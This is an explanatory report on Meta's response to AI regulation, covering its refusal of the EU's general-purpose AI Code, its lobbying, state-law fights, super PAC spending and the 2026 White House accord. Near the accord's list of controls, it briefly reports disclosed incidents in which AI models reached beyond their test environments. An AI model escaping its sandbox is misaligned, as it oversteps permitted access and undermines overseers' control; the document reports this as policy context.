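When Kaplan refused to sign, Meta's main public safety document was its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025. It followed from voluntary commitments that Meta and other developers made at an AI summit in Seoul the year before. Meta said it would not release a model it judged high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing one that posed a critical risk it could not mitigate. The original framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of human control or harmful manipulation, which the Code requires signatories to assess.

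For Llama 4, Meta published a model card, a short document that summarised its safety work and described the training data in general terms. The data included public posts from Instagram and Facebook. This description is much less detailed than the summary the Act requires, but Meta has until August 2027 to provide that summary for models already on the EU market.

Meta doesn't have that extra time for its newer models. It said in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) that it would release the model's most intensive reasoning mode only after finishing additional safety tests. This suggests care before release but gives little indication of whether the tests would satisfy the AI Office.

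Muse Wonder is likely to be a harder test. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta sells developers access to the model and uses it in the paid tier of its Muse agent, an assistant that carries out tasks for its user. Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). If the model is as capable as Meta says, it would almost certainly exceed the threshold for systemic risk, and Meta would then owe the additional duties for such models.

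### The code Meta did sign

On 28 July 2026 Meta announced it was signing the transparency code, the separate code on AI-generated content. Markus Reinisch, its head of public policy in Europe, said this fitted with the labelling work Meta had begun under Clegg in February 2024. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, he also warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people and add "regulatory complexity" for companies. Google had also signed a code while criticising the rules around it a year earlier.

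According to PPC Land, signatories must mark AI-generated images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens and offer a free tool for detecting marked content. By 2 February 2027, they must make their detection systems work with those of other companies.

The European Commission's list of 18 November 2026 includes Meta as a signatory of the section for providers of AI systems, but not of the section for "deployers", which covers the visible labelling of deepfakes and some published text. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed only as providers.

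Signing the transparency code does not reverse Meta's 2025 decision. That code covers what AI systems produce, while the Code that Kaplan rejected covers the models themselves, so a company can consistently accept one and refuse the other.

Still, the two decisions give some idea of which rules Meta will accept. Meta was already labelling content and working on technical standards with other companies, so the transparency code extended an existing programme. The 2025 Code would have let outside evaluators and researchers examine Meta's models and given the AI Office a detailed risk report by the time of release. The timing also differed. Meta announced its signature five days before the labelling duties took effect, whereas in July 2025 the Commission could not fine model providers for another year.

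### Whether EU rules have kept Meta's AI out of Europe

Kaplan predicted that the Code would hold back AI in Europe. Meta had already withheld or delayed several products there, but it mostly blamed data protection law. When it withheld its multimodal Llama models in July 2024, its complaint was about training on Europeans' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It still planned to release the models in Britain, where data protection law is nearly identical, because it found the regulatory environment there more predictable. Meta therefore seems to have been less concerned about the text of the law than about how EU regulators would apply it.

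The Meta AI assistant had a similar history. In June 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta in the EU, asked the company to delay training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta then postponed the assistant's European launch, saying that without local data it could offer only a second-rate product. The assistant arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its US launch, at first with only text chat. Meta blamed the delay on the complexity of Europe's regulatory system. The specific obstacle it had named was data protection, and the AI Act's duties for model providers had not yet begun.

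Meta's reasons for restricting Llama 4 are less clear. Every model in the family handled images, so the ban on EU licensees in its April 2025 use policy shut European developers out completely, though Europeans could still use products that others had built with Llama 4. The policy cited no law as the reason for the ban. Concern about the AI Act's duties, which were less than four months away, may have played a part, but the ban also continued a restriction that Meta had introduced over data protection.

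Muse reached Europe much faster. Meta launched the agent in September 2026 and brought it to Britain in November. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had reminded Meta before the launch that people must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. According to Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026), the agent launched in the EU on 7 December, about two weeks after the regulator's statement. Meta is not known to have blamed the AI Act for the gap.

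European rules have therefore delayed some products for Meta's users and developers and kept others from them, as Kaplan says. But most of the documented delay came from data protection law and began before the Code existed. Meta launched Muse in the EU four months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which suggests that the AI Act did not make Europe too risky a market for Meta. The launch is only indirect evidence about the Code, because Meta had not signed it.

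## Meta's campaign against AI rules in Brussels, Washington and the US states

Meta's refusal to sign the Code was part of a wider effort to delay, soften or replace AI rules. Kaplan presented much of the company's public case in Europe. Meta lobbied in Brussels and American state capitals and paid for election campaigns, while Zuckerberg dealt with President Trump directly.

### Delay in Brussels

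The "stop the clock" letter that Kaplan cited in July 2025 came from European companies, and Meta did not sign it. On 3 July the heads of 44 businesses, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a two-year pause in the AI Act. They complained that EU rules were unclear and overlapped, and wanted to give companies time to prepare and legislators time to simplify the law. The pause would cover the duties for general-purpose AI models, due the following month, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026.

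The Commission refused the next day, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there would be no pause and no grace period. Kaplan still endorsed the letter two weeks later. It was useful to him because the Commission could not dismiss a complaint from Airbus and Mercedes-Benz as American lobbying.

The Commission later changed its mind about half of the request. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, under which the high-risk rules would start only when technical standards and guidance were ready, with latest start dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the member states made these the actual start dates. They reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 and completed the law in July, just before the high-risk rules would have begun. Companies got 16 more months to comply for uses such as hiring software and another year for AI in regulated products.

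The duties the Code covers kept their original dates, so Meta got more time only for any of its systems that count as high-risk, not for the rules it was disputing.

Meta lobbied for changes, but there is no public evidence that it or Kaplan changed the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, ranked Meta in 2025 as the technology industry's biggest lobbying spender in Brussels, at about €10 million a year. Meta's German subsidiary also filed the request, described earlier, to revise the Code. But many others wanted a delay too. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause before the companies wrote their letter, and Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, asked in September 2025 for a pause in the high-risk rules. The missing standards would have been a problem whatever Meta did.

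A companion proposal from the Commission on the same day in November may matter more to Meta. It would amend the GDPR to say that developers can rely on "legitimate interest", instead of consent, to train AI on personal data. Meta already uses that legal ground to train on Europeans' public posts, and data protection has caused most of the company's documented delays in Europe.

### Appeals to the White House

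Zuckerberg announced in January 2025 that Meta would work with Trump to "push back on governments around the world" that were going after American companies. He singled out Europe for laws that he said institutionalised censorship and made it hard to build anything innovative.

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February, Kaplan said that if a company suffered discriminatory treatment, its home government should hear about it, and "I think we will do that with President Trump" (Hetzner, 2025). The headline of Hetzner's article, *Zuckerberg's new policy chief warns EU Meta will run to Trump*, turns this conditional statement into a threat to call the president whenever Meta feels unfairly punished. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Is Ready to Bring Trump Into Play* (2025), Kaplan left it to the administration to judge whether the EU's fines were unfair. Still, he was speaking to European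 leaders two days after Vice President J.D. Vance had berated them from the same stage, and they almost certainly understood that Meta might seek Trump's help.

Meta's own summary, *Joel Kaplan at the Munich Security Conference*, does not mention Trump. It describes a talk about the value of open-source AI and the need for Americans and Europeans to promote it together. Kaplan probably meant both messages. But the EU penalties Meta had received by then, more than $3 billion by Hetzner's count, were for breaking privacy and antitrust law, not the AI Act.

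On 23 April 2025, the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, for making users either accept personalised advertising or pay for a subscription. Besides accusing Brussels of handicapping American businesses, as quoted earlier, Kaplan said that Chinese and European companies operated under different standards, and that forcing Meta to change its business model amounted to a multibillion-dollar tariff. The White House called the fines on Meta and Apple a novel form of economic extortion.

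"Tariff" was a shrewd choice of word, since Trump had already offered to answer such measures with tariffs. In a memorandum of 21 February, he told officials to consider tariffs against governments that imposed digital taxes, fines and other burdens on American companies. On 25 August he threatened substantial additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg had discussed digital taxes with Trump at the White House shortly before. In December the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral, which had signed the Code.

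These threats concerned digital taxes and platform laws far more than the AI Act. They also fitted Trump's wider trade policy, so it is hard to say how much Meta's requests contributed. Kaplan and Zuckerberg at least encouraged a government that was already inclined to act.

Meta had asked Washington to treat its regulatory disputes as trade disputes. In January 2026 this approach became a risk to the company, because it made Meta an obvious target in an unrelated trade dispute. Trump had threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland, and European politicians were discussing retaliation against American services. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Kaplan warned against retaliation aimed at technology firms.

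The Commission has consistently answered that Europe has a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its laws apply to every company operating in the EU, wherever it is based. The record mostly supports this. A tariff falls only on foreign goods, whereas the Digital Markets Act applies to platforms above a certain size, including those of the Dutch company Booking and China's ByteDance. Most of the companies it covers are American, however, so it affects them more in practice. The claim of discrimination is even weaker for AI models, because the French company Mistral has the same duties as Meta.

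### State laws and campaign money

Meta objected to American state AI legislation before Kaplan took charge. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that cost more than $100 million and take more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill would have required developers to adopt a safety protocol, be able to shut down models under their control, and submit to outside audits. It would also have let the state sue if a developer's breach led to serious harm. Meta argued that the bill would discourage open release by holding developers responsible for what others did with their models, and that it relied on standards that did not yet exist. Kaplan made a similar complaint about the Code in February 2025.

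Google and OpenAI also opposed the bill, while Anthropic concluded that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

California's next attempt, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was much less demanding. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits. After Newsom had signed the law, Meta called it a step towards balanced regulation. Meta also supports federal limits on state laws, which could still undo SB 53. But it did accept a binding law on frontier models, which it had not done a year earlier.

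In New York, the opposition came largely through industry groups. The legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for the largest models, in June 2025. Late that year, the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM had founded to promote open AI, bought advertisements against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The Alliance's members also include universities and many other companies, so its campaign is only indirect evidence of Meta's position.

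Meta preferred to stop states from legislating on AI at all. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump revived the idea in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot invalidate those laws by itself.

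After the Senate vote, Meta began spending on state legislative elections. In August 2025 it set up a political committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California with $20 million. Brian Rice, now Meta's head of US government affairs, said at the time that regulation in Sacramento could stifle innovation and threaten California's lead in technology. A month later Meta launched the American Technology Excellence Project, with $45 million for races in other states. By February 2026 it had added two more committees, Forge the Future Project for Republican candidates and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. These began with primaries in Texas and Illinois. The four committees planned to spend about $65 million in total.

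American law lets such committees, known as super PACs, spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. State races are cheap compared with congressional ones, so $65 million can pay for a lot of campaigning. Meta's committees are separate from Leading the Future, a larger network funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the opposite side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

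### A federal regulator and the White House accord

A single national regulator might have appealed to Meta if its main worry were a patchwork of state laws. In the summer of 2026 the White House was considering one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerages supervise themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, under the plan, AI companies would pay for the body and its tests, and the process would initially be voluntary. Critics replied that self-regulatory bodies can have conflicts of interest, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has long argued about FINRA.

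Zuckerberg raised concerns about a national regulator in a call with Trump during the week of 17 August, according to a senior White House official. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Trump placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. That is a milder intervention than the headline implies, though the choice of appointees can determine how much a regulator does.

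Neither of the options under discussion was a conventional government agency. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, describes the alternative to the FINRA model as a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. She places the call in a pattern in which binding reviews of AI models become voluntary after companies talk to the White House. Trump's planned order on vetting models, which he postponed in May, does not quite fit this pattern because it was voluntary from the start. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had reportedly warned him that the order would work as a licensing regime in practice and that a later president could make it compulsory (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear whether Zuckerberg had any part in the decision to postpone it.

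Six weeks after the call, Meta signed a safety commitment that Zuckerberg had drafted. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is named after Trump's preferred term for AI. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg was sitting next to House Speaker Mike Johnson. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but Politico confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting.

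The signatories agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
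2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The concern about hacking was topical. Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

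The accord has no penalties and no timetable. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) nevertheless treats the accord as a formal endorsement of self-regulation, and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with Europe's approach. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do.

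Meta signed the accord but not the EU's Code. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both. Microsoft and Amazon signed only the Code, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch.

The accord's third layer, independent external evaluation, is awkward for Meta's case against the Code, because it was the clearest example of the Code adding to the AI Act and Zuckerberg put a version of it into his own draft. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, whereas signatories of the Code must also report to a public authority that can act on the results.

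### Meta's reasons and its critics

Meta's most frequent argument is about China. Kaplan said in June 2026 that Meta spent most of its time with government on policies that would help "us to win the battle with China" (*Meta not focused on Trump’s idea for government ownership of AI*, 2026). Zuckerberg made the argument most fully in an essay of about 6,500 words on 10 August, a week before his call with Trump. He warned that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. He argued that rivals copy innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" (PPC Land).

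If leads are that short, a long approval process could indeed set a developer back. But SB 53 requires no approval before release. The Code requires a safety assessment first, which can take time, yet developers who signed it have kept releasing models. Zuckerberg himself suggested that frontier developers share partly trained versions of new models with the government so that officials could review them before training ended, which could reduce the delay. His proposal would give Washington earlier access than the Code normally gives the AI Office, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that outside scrutiny is unworkable.

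Zuckerberg's other main argument, in *The Future is for Everyone*, is that the danger lies in a few institutions controlling the most capable AI, and that the remedy is to distribute it widely. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. Open-weight models help distribute AI, and some of Meta's opponents agree with that approach. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital rights group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but accepted its case for open source and decentralisation. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, questioned whether Meta would act on its stated principles. There is reason to question this, because the essay supports open weights in general but commits Meta to releasing only "some" models. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto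 on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) also notes that Meta had spent the previous year or so building models it could keep proprietary and charge for.

The patchwork argument has a real basis, since a developer cannot easily offer a different model in each of 50 states. It explains Meta's support for federal limits on state laws, but not the company's resistance in Europe, where the AI Act replaces 27 possible national laws with one, or Zuckerberg's concerns about a national regulator. A uniform rule can still be a bad one, but in that case Meta is objecting to what the rule requires rather than to variation between laws.

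Meta fought SB 1047, backed the moratorium on state AI laws and refused to sign the Code, while Zuckerberg drafted an accord without penalties. Much of this record fits critics' conclusion that Meta opposes binding rules at every level and offers voluntary ones instead. However, the Code was itself voluntary, so a preference for voluntary commitments cannot fully explain Meta's refusal. The Code's link to a law with an outside enforcer probably mattered more.

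Meta has also supported some binding rules. It backed the Take It Down Act, a federal law of May 2025 that requires platforms such as Facebook and Instagram to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Zuckerberg also supports export controls on advanced chips, though these mainly restrain Chinese competitors and have little effect on Meta. Meta also approved of SB 53 and signed the EU's transparency code, but both involved work that it was largely doing already.

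Meta has accepted binding rules about harmful content and about publishing its safety plans, so "at every level" is too strong. It has resisted rules that would let a public authority question its judgement about whether a frontier model is safe to release. The main exception is Zuckerberg's proposal to share unfinished models with the American government, which he made on the understanding that review would not delay a release.
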